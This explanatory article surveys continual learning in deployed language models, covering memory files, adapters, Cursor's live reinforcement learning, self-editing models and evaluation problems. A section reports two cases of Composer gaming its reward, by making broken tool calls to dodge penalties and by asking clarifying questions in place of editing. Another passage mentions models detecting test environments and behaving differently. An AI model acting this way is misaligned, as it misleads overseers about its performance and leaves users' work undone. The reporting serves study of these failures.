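# Models that keep learning after release: data integrity, rollback and monitoring

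## What it means for a model to keep learning after release

Continual learning is lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by what it encounters after release, without retraining from scratch. Most language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, do not learn this way. A developer trains the model on a very large body of text, tests it and releases it, and nothing users type afterwards changes it. Some systems now keep notes from one conversation to the next, or their developers retrain them at short intervals on what users accept and reject.

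A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences the other. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news explainer from Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them little by little until the network responds usefully. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

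### What freezing secures

Developers usually train a model, freeze it (stop adjusting its weights), evaluate it and then release it. Evaluation depends on the freeze. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release, its report describes what people will use because the released model has the same weights as the tested one. Fazl Barez makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The argument applies beyond government testing. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chan observed that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models (making them behave as intended) assume a single static base model.

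Developers replace a frozen model by gathering feedback, training a new version, testing it and swapping it in. Each version is fixed and has its own test results, which stop applying when the next version replaces it. Outsiders find this harder to rely on, because companies disclose little about how often they update. Barez concedes that today's model only *might* be identical to yesterday's.

### One coding assistant, frozen and then learning

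Barez gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. The frozen version, whose training ended in January, has no information about a programming library released in March. It also keeps making a mistake in a team's code that the team has corrected a hundred times.

Within a single conversation, a correction influences the model's later replies. The model produces each reply from its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, which includes the instructions, the open files and the conversation so far. When the conversation ends, the model loses that text, and its weights are unchanged. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change the model either, according to Transformer.

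Now suppose that CodeBot learns by adjusting its weights when programmers accept, reject or rewrite its suggestions. The acceptances and rejections are the learning signal, which determines what behaviour the update strengthens. The sequence of interactions and documents from which CodeBot learns is its learning stream. After six months, the weights differ from those of the first month and from those the testers examined. The testers' report still describes M, but the programmers are using M′ or M″. Barez describes this gap between the fixed model that is tested and the changing one that people use.

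Part of the same benefit is available more cheaply. CodeBot could write "this team indents with tabs" into a file, and the software around the model could copy that file into the context window at the start of every session. Such a file is a memory store. The weights never move, yet the behaviour changes and the change lasts. Programmers already work like this. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a 2026 series of essays, counts the CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md files in which coding agents keep their working lessons as early forms of continual learning. (An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by editing files.)

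Developers have had a technical reason for not updating a model's weights after release. A network stores what it has learned across the same weights, so training on new material changes weights that older abilities depend on. The resulting loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. They disagree about how bad it still is. Transformer presents it as just as inevitable in today's large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, takes a milder view because developers already train large models in successive stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. That is a strong argument, at least for large models, though the essay acknowledges that scale has reduced the problem without removing it.

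A system can also lose an ability when its weights stay fixed and only its text changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model with eight billion weights as it moves through three unrelated tasks. One of them, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and rewrites only the standing instructions that precede each query. With GEPA, the model's accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back once the optimisation moved on to biology. This result comes from one small model and one fixed order of tasks.

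### Four levels

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by what experience changes. They contrast three levels of continual learning with a frozen system. The last column of the table applies their scheme to CodeBot.

| Level | What changes through use | How long the change lasts | CodeBot after a correction about tabs |
|---|---|---|---|
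| Frozen | Nothing; each query stands alone | No change | Makes the same mistake at the next query |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | Uses tabs for the rest of the conversation |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Saves a note and uses tabs next week |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the structure of the agent itself | Across sessions | Uses tabs next week with no note to consult |

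"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in Barez's post. A chatbot with fixed weights that takes the previous question into account already counts as an in-context learner, so hardly any chat product is fully frozen on this scale.

The levels can combine, and content can pass from one to another. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent with a core model, a small working memory for the current task and a long-term memory that outlasts the task. The agent adds to its long-term memory during use. Occasionally, away from outside input, it replays what it has stored and distils the useful part into the core model's weights. A correction could then start as a line in a conversation, become a note in long-term memory and end up in the weights.

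Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that a user deliberately starts, and new versions that a developer releases. Both are one-off acts, and they are interested in adaptation that runs continuously and by itself. A yearly release is easy to tell apart from continuous adaptation, but the distinction is harder to draw for a company such as Cursor, which retrains its coding model on user activity as often as every few hours. Barez asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions, or ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

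### The state of a system

The same paper gives a compact way to write all this down. At any moment the system has an internal state z, which bundles together whatever experience can alter: earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, weights, settings. Given an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution

p(· | z, x),

where the dot stands for any output the system could produce. After each turn an update rule turns z into a new z, using the input, the output and any feedback that came back. In an in-context system the part of z that moves is the contents of the context window. A storage-based system adds the memory store, and in a parameter-based system the weights move too.

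When a system is frozen, z is constant, so the odds of each answer depend only on x. The same question can still get different answers, because each answer is drawn at random, but the odds stay the same across days and users. A test before release estimates those odds for a sample of questions, at the z of the release. Once z changes, the estimate is evidence about the product only so far as the change has not affected the relevant answers, and the test itself cannot show how much it has.

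A model that keeps learning can differ between users as well as over time. If each copy of CodeBot learns separately, two programmers who install it on the same day have different systems by the end of the week. If the developer pools the learning instead, they share one system, and what either of them types can change the answers the other gets. Storage-based and parameter-based systems can both work either way.

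CodeBot also learns partly from its own earlier output. When it suggests a library and the programmer adopts it, the next day's files, from which CodeBot learns, are full of that library. Partly for this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system's behaviour changes over time as well as how it behaves at the start.

### What counts as continual learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post first defines continual learning broadly enough to fit nearly all of the above, as a model updating its behaviour over time in response to new observations, without retraining from scratch. It then narrows the term to changes in the weights, which excludes a chatbot that recalls a user's name or looks something up in a document. Barez makes this distinction because people can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but removing harmful patterns from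 the weights requires precise changes that nobody knows how to make reliably.

In older usage, continual learning means updating a model's weights. The research field began with the question of how a network can learn task B without forgetting task A, and Dorovatas and colleagues attribute its long-standing difficulty with forgetting to the habit of putting all new knowledge into a single model's weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, also uses the term to mean weight updates from deployment, but raises the possibility that nobody will need them if six months of work can fit into a context window.

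Pacchiardi and colleagues include stored memory in their definition of continual learning. So does *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, which defines a continual learner as any agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, its context window, its memory, its tools or the program that calls the model. The argument for this wider definition is that agents are now "weights plus context", as Letta, a vendor of agent software, puts it, so a definition limited to weights omits the context that also shapes their behaviour. Some people still assume the narrower definition. A draft definition circulated for *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers, mentioned only "persistent updates", but two comments took it to require changes to the weights.

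Barez wrote the Oxford post and co-wrote the Pacchiardi paper, which suggests that the two definitions serve different purposes more than they reflect a disagreement. The narrow one covers the changes that are hardest to reverse, while the broad one covers every system whose release tests may no longer describe the product. The narrow definition contrasts deleting a document with operating on the weights, but that contrast holds only while the documents and the weights stay separate. If an agent like the one Dorovatas and colleagues propose had trained on a note, deleting the note would not undo the changes that training made to the weights.

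*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* instead defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes, by whatever mechanism. This definition is useful for comparing methods but is a poor guide to safety, because a coding assistant that slowly becomes more willing to write malware has changed a great deal without becoming more competent at its job. For testing and repair, the important property is that a change persists, whether it is good or bad.

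Continual learning is still rare under the narrow definition. Barez wrote in January 2026 that it had not arrived at scale for frontier models, the most capable ones. Retraining loops like Cursor's are the closest thing to it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most chat platforms now keep some textual memory of their users, so continual learning is already common under the broad definition.

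The ambiguity also affects forecasts. In the *Perspectives on continual learning* survey, five of the seven respondents who answered the question put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%. The same write-up quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in February 2026 expected skills and context to solve most of the problem, and thought this would be clear within the year. He and the respondents may disagree less about the technology than about what "continual learning" means.

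### Three questions for a system that changes

Under either definition, whoever runs a learning CodeBot faces questions that a frozen one hardly raises once it is in use.

A frozen CodeBot learned from data its developer assembled, but one that keeps learning takes in whatever its users type. That data is harder to trust because some users may try poisoning, which means planting data so that a system learns something its developer did not intend.

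The model's behaviour can drift from that of the reference checkpoint, which testers examined in full, through changes each too small to notice on its own.

A developer can remove a bad lesson through rollback, which returns the model to an earlier saved state. But if that state is six months old, rollback also discards six months of useful corrections. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data and keep the rest, which is close to the precise editing that Barez says nobody can yet do reliably.

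## How released systems are updated

Anyone who wants to check or remove something a system has learned must first know where it is stored. It may be in a text file, in a small block of added weights, in the model's main weights, or in a part of the network that changes while the model produces an answer. The location largely determines who else it affects, how soon it takes effect and whether a person can read it.

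### Memory stores

The software around CodeBot can copy a single short file of notes into the context window in full. As sessions add more records, it has to select the relevant ones first. A common method is to convert each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The software converts the user's request in the same way and fetches the records whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

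This selection often goes wrong. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay on AI agents and markets, complains that the memory system in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, routinely makes the model end replies with something irrelevant, such as a link between a question about fruit flies and the user's job search. The software can also fail to fetch a relevant note, which is harder to spot. If it misses the note about tabs, CodeBot behaves as if nobody had corrected it, although the note is still in the file.

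A memory store can change after every message, without any training. The change usually affects one user, but notes kept alongside a team's shared code reach everyone who works on that code. People can open the file and correct or delete a line. That advantage shrinks once the store holds thousands of records that nobody looks at, and disappears in experimental systems that save memories as arrays of the model's internal numbers instead of text. Every record inserted into the context window takes up room and adds to the cost of the answer.

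### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources than retraining the whole model because the developer trains far fewer weights.

A language model consists largely of matrices, rectangular tables of weights. Take a matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which turns one list of 4,096 numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry, and there are 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 of them. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns a correction, which it builds from two thin matrices:

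W = W₀ + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter adds 131,072, or 0.78% of the original count. A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The correction therefore has far less freedom than full fine-tuning. A developer who wants more freedom can raise the rank, though rank 32 doubles the number of added values. At two bytes per number, the rank-16 adapter takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 34 megabytes for the original matrix.

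Training normally starts with B set to zero, so BA is also zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. The developer then trains the model on examples, such as code that programmers have corrected, adjusting A and B in small steps to reduce its error.

After training an adapter, the operator can keep it separate and compute W₀x + BAx for each input x, or add the product BA to W₀ permanently. Keeping it separate lets one base model serve many customers with an adapter each, and makes the adapter easier to detach later. The merged matrix is no larger than the original and needs no extra computation to run, but the operator can no longer tell from its entries which part came from the adapter.

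*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning methods, describes the trade-off in designs that add new weights and freeze the old ones. Learning new material does little damage to old abilities, but learning one task also helps less with others, the number of stored modules grows, and answers take slightly longer. If a hundred teams each train their own CodeBot adapter, one team's training can't spoil another team's adapter, but its corrections don't benefit the other teams either.

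An adapter changes whenever its operator runs a training job. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes an AI worker whose weights change every night, but as a goal, not a product. A person can read the examples used to train an adapter, but the 131,072 numbers that training produces have no labels. Other methods limit changes within the model itself. Sparse memory finetuning, for instance, updates only the memory slots that new material activates most.

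### Reinforcement learning from live use

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers normally compute this score, called the reward, in a simulated environment where they can check the result, for example by running the code that the model wrote.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes two obstacles to learning from live use. Users and their computers mostly return text, such as an error message or a description of what happened, and standard reinforcement learning cannot use text directly. The company that trains the model also typically has no access to the user's environment, so it cannot rerun the task to check whether the user or the model was right.

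One solution is to have the model interpret the text. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) collects the conversation so far, the model's response and the user's next message, such as "this breaks on Windows". With that complaint in its context window, the model assigns different probabilities to the words of its earlier answer. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities even when the complaint is absent. This is self-distillation, because the model that sees the complaint serves as the teacher of the same model without it. Training this way on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, improved instruction-following on standard tests, reportedly without harming other abilities. The method can also adapt a model to one person through continued use.

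Deciding how broadly a lesson applies is a separate problem. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a single reply may call for several changes that each apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. "Use tabs", for example, could apply to one file, one team or every programmer. A note in a memory store keeps the original wording, so someone can reconsider its scope later, but a weight update requires that decision when the update is made.

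#### Cursor Tab

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of live reinforcement learning on two of its models. All the performance figures come from the company itself.

The smaller model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes work by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain to reduce unwanted suggestions. Sometimes nobody could guess the programmer's next action from the code alone, and Tab should then show nothing.

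A separate filter can decide which suggestions to withhold. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, scored each suggestion on 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold some suggestions.

Jackson and his co-authors illustrate this with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

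0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average is positive only when p is above 0.25. At p = 0.4 a suggestion gains 0.15 on average, so training pushes Tab towards making it, while at p = 0.1 it loses 0.15, so training pushes Tab towards staying silent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training method, policy gradient, relies on a formula that is usually written

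∇J = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ].

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model would do a in state s. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to move the weights. For each action, the formula takes the change to the weights that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the reward, then averages the results.

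The average has to be taken over the current model's actions. Once Cursor updates the weights, its recorded suggestions come from the previous model, so it releases the new checkpoint to users to collect new ones. This makes release, which normally comes at the end of training, a repeated step within it. Each round of rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative to the old model and the two models had equally many occasions to suggest something, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, nearly all of the improvement is that Tab shows them fewer unwanted suggestions.

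#### Composer

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Most of its training happens before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, trained it further on text and code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano explains why live learning cannot replace training in simulation. People abandon a bad model, so they stop giving it feedback. In simulation, a developer can also have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a real user provides one attempt, and a strange result spoils that person's work. But a programmer is harder to simulate than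 a programmer's computer, and Cassano adds that models sometimes detect a fake environment and behave differently in it.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates Composer while people are using it. Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. The company gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards. It then calculates new weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

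A new checkpoint must pass a set of tests, or update gate, before it reaches users. The post names only one of these tests, the company's own coding benchmark, CursorBench, and gives no pass marks.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time, an A/B test. It ran the comparison in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The learning model produced these changes:

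| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before the response | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and the post gives no sample size or margin of error. The first two measures may also overlap with the user reactions Cursor uses to compute rewards. If so, they show that the training worked as intended but are weaker evidence that programmers are better off. Cursor has kept the method, and an August 2026 copy of its *Introducing Composer 2.5* still reports that the company ships improved checkpoints several times a day.

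All users get the same updated model, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or kinds of work. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but agents that work alone for hours will get it later, so Cassano expects to lengthen the update cycle for them.

Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for Composer, explains in the Sequoia podcast how the companies move new weights between distant computing centres during training. A full copy takes up about a terabyte, but one training step changes relatively few weights, so they send only the differences, which can be 20 times smaller. Cursor uses the same technology for its live updates. The list of differences records exactly which weights changed, but nobody can tell from it how the model will behave differently.

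#### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved broken tool calls. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained a broken call. Failing a task normally brought a negative reward, but Composer could avoid it by making a broken call, so it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

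In the second case, training favoured asking a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, which looked like desirable behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask in place however rarely Composer edited. Without a correction, the share of interactions with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

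Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, since real users want their work done and every hack amounts to a bug report. This argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both cases it did not, and someone noticed the clarifying questions because they were watching the editing rate. A habit that didn't affect any metric Cursor tracked could have lasted much longer.

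### Weights that change while a model runs

Running a trained model to get answers, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged in most models. Titans, a family of designs from Google researchers, adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model processes text.

For each piece of text the system computes a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under it. The memory network M tries to produce v from k, and its error is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖². Leaving out a term that carries momentum from earlier steps, the update is

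M ← (1 − α)M − η∇ℓ,

where η sets the size of the step and α sets how quickly old content fades. Text that the memory predicts badly causes a large error and so a large change, which means that surprising material leaves the strongest trace. The rest of the model stays fixed. Whether anything survives the conversation depends on whether the operator saves the altered memory network.

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes giving a model several blocks of memory that each update at their own frequency. One block might change every few words and another only after a long document. These speeds fall between the two extremes of a frozen chatbot, whose context changes with every word while its weights never change. The paper's prototype, Hope, combines such blocks with a version of the Titans architecture that modifies its own way of updating.

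IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports Google's finding that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer (the design behind most current language models) and several older kinds of network. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect interviewed for the article, does not think this solves forgetting, but he thinks spreading updates over several speeds helps. *Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural result of compressing a long stream of experience into a network of limited size.

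### Models that choose their own updates

In Titans and Hope, the update follows rules that designers fixed or that training produced beforehand. Another line of research has the model write its own training material, in words or code. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such system, SEAL, and calls this material a self-edit.

Suppose SEAL receives the release notes for a new programming library. It writes out a list of implications, such as which old commands no longer work. An ordinary training procedure then fits an adapter to that list, and the adapted model answers questions about the library without seeing the notes. In symbols,

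θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE),

where θ is the old set of weights, SE the self-edit, SFT supervised fine-tuning (training on example text) and θ′ the new weights. A second loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model proposes several, the researchers test the weights that result from each, and the model then trains on the self-edits that helped.

SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about short passages, answered without the passages. Its own training material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the model wrote self-edits that set how to vary the examples and how long to train. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts after practice at writing self-edits, compared with 20% without that practice and 0% with no weight update. The 72.5% represents 29 of 40 attempts, as the test used only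 eight puzzles with five self-edits each. The model was also very small, and the researchers had selected the puzzles because it could solve them under ideal settings.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers, at least while it learns to write self-edits. A company that gives CodeBot its release notes does not usually supply such questions. The model also controls only part of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that in both studies the model chooses only the training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

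#### The Illinois preprint

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that changes its weights by writing code, without any training procedure. Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities released the preprint in November 2026.

The model was Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In each session it received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python workspace in which it could read and replace the weights of a copy of itself. The workspace blocked every standard training tool. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare answers with and without an edit, and then submitted or withdrew the edit. In the main experiment, the surrounding software also tested each edit once on problems that the model could not see before making that choice.

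The model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. On 490 new problems, the three edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The largest gain was from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the smallest was not statistically significant. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes two earlier sessions in which the model also submitted nothing. In an experiment without the outside check, the model withdrew its edit in one session and gained 1.1 points in another.

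Accuracy rose from session to session, as Fan and colleagues emphasise, but this is not strong evidence that improvements accumulate. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains do not add up, and nothing in the procedure made a later edit better than an earlier one. Three different gains will be in ascending order by chance one time in six.

The gains also come from fixing one narrow fault. The unedited model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times, and the grading counted such answers as wrong. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers hit the limit. This is a real improvement in stopping, but it gives little sign that the model reasons better or has learned anything new.

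Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise to itself, solved nothing in its own tests and withdrew at the last moment. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but four sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule.

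They also asked the undamaged 27-billion-parameter model to repair a copy of itself in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. The damaged copy solved no problems. Without opening the original weights, the model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. These changes brought accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the changes to the healthy matrices had lowered it.

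These edits are far easier to inspect than the output of training. Each one is a short program that names the matrices it changes, and Fan and colleagues compare it to a commit, a recorded software change that a programmer can review and reverse. But a reviewer who reads "add 0.5 to this setting" cannot tell from it how the model will answer a medical question. The experiments measured accuracy and whether answers finished. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every self-made model after an evaluation that covers safety as well as the task. In an article from its automated newsroom, The Rio Times reported finding no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

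### What laboratories and platforms offered by late 2026

In the frontier laboratories' general-purpose assistants, the visible form of continual learning was stored text. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning in summer 2026 as consisting entirely of text files that software inserts into the context. Some people at the laboratories had expected more. Transformer quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

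It is harder to establish what the laboratories do with the conversations they collect. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* claims that they throw away their most valuable data. In their post on Cursor's Tab, Jackson and colleagues write that most other providers train on static datasets or the work of paid labellers, and release new models only every few months. Both descriptions come from outsiders, and Cursor has a commercial reason to distinguish its product from its rivals'. Neither shows that laboratories exclude user conversations when training their next models, or that they never adjust current models unannounced.

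Companies can get weight updates from training platforms. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a public preview of a service that records what a customer's agents do and uses the records to retrain open models, either through an adapter or by changing all the weights. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, automates more of the process. Inc. Russia reports that a customer connects an open model to its working applications, and the platform collects data on the model's performance and retrains it automatically. Harvey, one of its clients, uses the platform to train models on contract analysis. Trajectory's competitors include Prime Intellect, Applied Compute and Tinker, the platform of Thinking Machines Lab. Trajectory's founders insist that people stay in control of the training.

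These announcements show that the tools exist, but they are much weaker evidence of how many customers retrain continuously rather than once or twice, how often their models change, and what tests a new checkpoint has to pass. Users of a law firm's assistant would have trouble telling whether it learns from them every night or was fine-tuned once in the spring.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | Who shares the change | How often | Can a person read it? |
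|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Notes and past conversations | Stored records; the weights stay fixed | One user, or a team with a common store | Up to every message | Yes, if the records are text |
| Adapter | Training examples or rewards | Small added matrices | Everyone whose requests run through the adapter | Whenever the operator trains it | The examples, but not the weights |
| Reinforcement learning from live use (Tab, Composer) | Users' reactions, converted into rewards | The model's main weights | Every user of the model | 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, about five hours for Composer | No |
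| Memory that updates during inference (Titans, Hope) | The text the model is processing | The weights of the memory blocks | One conversation, unless the operator saves and shares the result | Continuously, at one or several speeds | No |
| Self-written training material (SEAL, experimental) | A new document or a few examples | An adapter | Whoever runs the adapted model | Once per document or task | The material, but not the weights |
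| Direct self-editing (Fan and colleagues, experimental) | Graded answers and the model's own weights | Chosen values in the main weights | Whoever runs the edited copy | At most one edit per session | The code, but not its full effect on behaviour |

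## Extension of present architectures or new paradigm

Memory files, adapters and Cursor's retraining loops all start with an ordinary language model and add something to it. This suggests that continual learning extends what present models can do rather than being a new kind of AI. That thesis combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The architectural claim is that developers do not need a different kind of network. The claim about ability is that continual learning extends the abilities models already have rather than adding a new kind. The safety claim is that present methods of testing and control still work, with some changes.

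### Whether the network has to change

The need to keep learning is older than the transformer. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues point out in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that attempts to consolidate knowledge step by step go back to early expert systems, and that reinforcement learning emphasised adaptation. Continual learning is also a matter of degree, and a developer can move from yearly releases to much more frequent updates while keeping the same network.

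*Nested Learning* argues that the transformer itself is the obstacle, because no part of it updates at a speed between its constantly changing context and its fixed weights. But the paper's own experiments suggest that an existing transformer can be extended to address this. As Samuel Knoche describes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), the researchers replaced some of the fixed blocks in Llama 3, a finished transformer from Meta, with blocks that keep updating, and trained the result on another 15 billion tokens. They then had it learn to translate two languages with few written sources, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its context. A standard model lost much of its Manchu when it learned Kalamang. The modified model, with blocks updating at three speeds, nearly matched the score it would have reached by learning one language alone.

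They also trained Hope, their full design without standard attention, from scratch. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights, and ordinary transformers still beat it at recalling details from short texts. These results show that changing the architecture can help at small scale, but they leave open whether a large, unmodified transformer could achieve the same through notes and retraining.

The unmodified transformer is also cheaper to run for now. A provider can save money by processing many users' requests together, because they all run on the same weights. Much of that saving is lost if the weights change separately for each user, and in Hope almost all the weights can change within a session. Knoche therefore expects the first applications to compute updates offline and share them among many users, which is roughly what Cursor does.

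### Whether context can replace weight updates

The easiest way to extend a model is to give it more text without changing its weights. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, context windows have been growing 30-fold a year, and the best models are getting much better at using them. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that better use of notes and longer contexts will make continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. In its author's experience, Claude ignored an irrelevant note that Kimi K2.5 always worked into its replies.

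Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that giving a model more context solves the wrong problem. More context helps the model keep track of information, but he thinks real continual learning builds new knowledge, including new concepts, and then builds on it. He gives the example of a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35, and argues that no set of notes given to the 15-year-old would replace those 20 years.

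Byrnes illustrates the argument with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context window and is asked hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail.

Byrnes bases this claim on how a transformer processes text. To produce each token, the model passes its context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If none of these ideas is in the weights, the model has to work through the whole chain within its layers, and then do so again for the next token. Byrnes argues that writing notes does not help, because the notes use the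 same unfamiliar concepts and only add to the text the model has to process.

The best reply comes from a commenter on Byrnes's post. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token it reads in a KV cache, which it can use when processing later tokens. If the model works out what a matrix is, writes a clear explanation and reads it back, the results stored at the end of the explanation could represent the new concept in a form its early layers can use. The model could then explain matrix multiplication in terms of that concept, and so on. Each token the model writes carries the last layer's result back to the first layer, so the number of steps has no fixed limit. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations it can use and for detecting when an explanation hasn't worked.

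This reply shows that learning through context is possible in principle, but not that it is practical. Another commenter points out that each step compresses a rich internal state into a single token before the next step begins. The defender of context accepts this and agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test, claiming only that models "might be able to get by". He adds that, even so, automating AI research may not require any idea as new as linear algebra was. That seems a stronger argument for the extension thesis, because most jobs do not require inventing a branch of mathematics.

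Byrnes also doubts that imitating another learner can teach a model to learn. He imagines training a transformer on the moves of a game-playing program as the program improves over a million rounds, then freezing the transformer's weights. He expects the transformer to play about as well as the program did in those rounds, but not to keep improving as the program would. The program improved by changing its weights millions of times, and the frozen transformer would have to reproduce those changes in its temporary activations alone.

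Commenters offered as counterexamples published experiments in which a transformer trained on records of learning seemed to learn new tasks from context. In the case they discussed most, the person who had cited the paper agreed that a graph he had relied on did not show the student overtaking its teacher. Another commenter built a small LSTM, an older type of network, that imitated a simple learning rule for 50 steps and then kept learning until step 100. This is only mild evidence against Byrnes's view, because the task was tiny and an LSTM carries a changing state forward in a way that a standard transformer does not.

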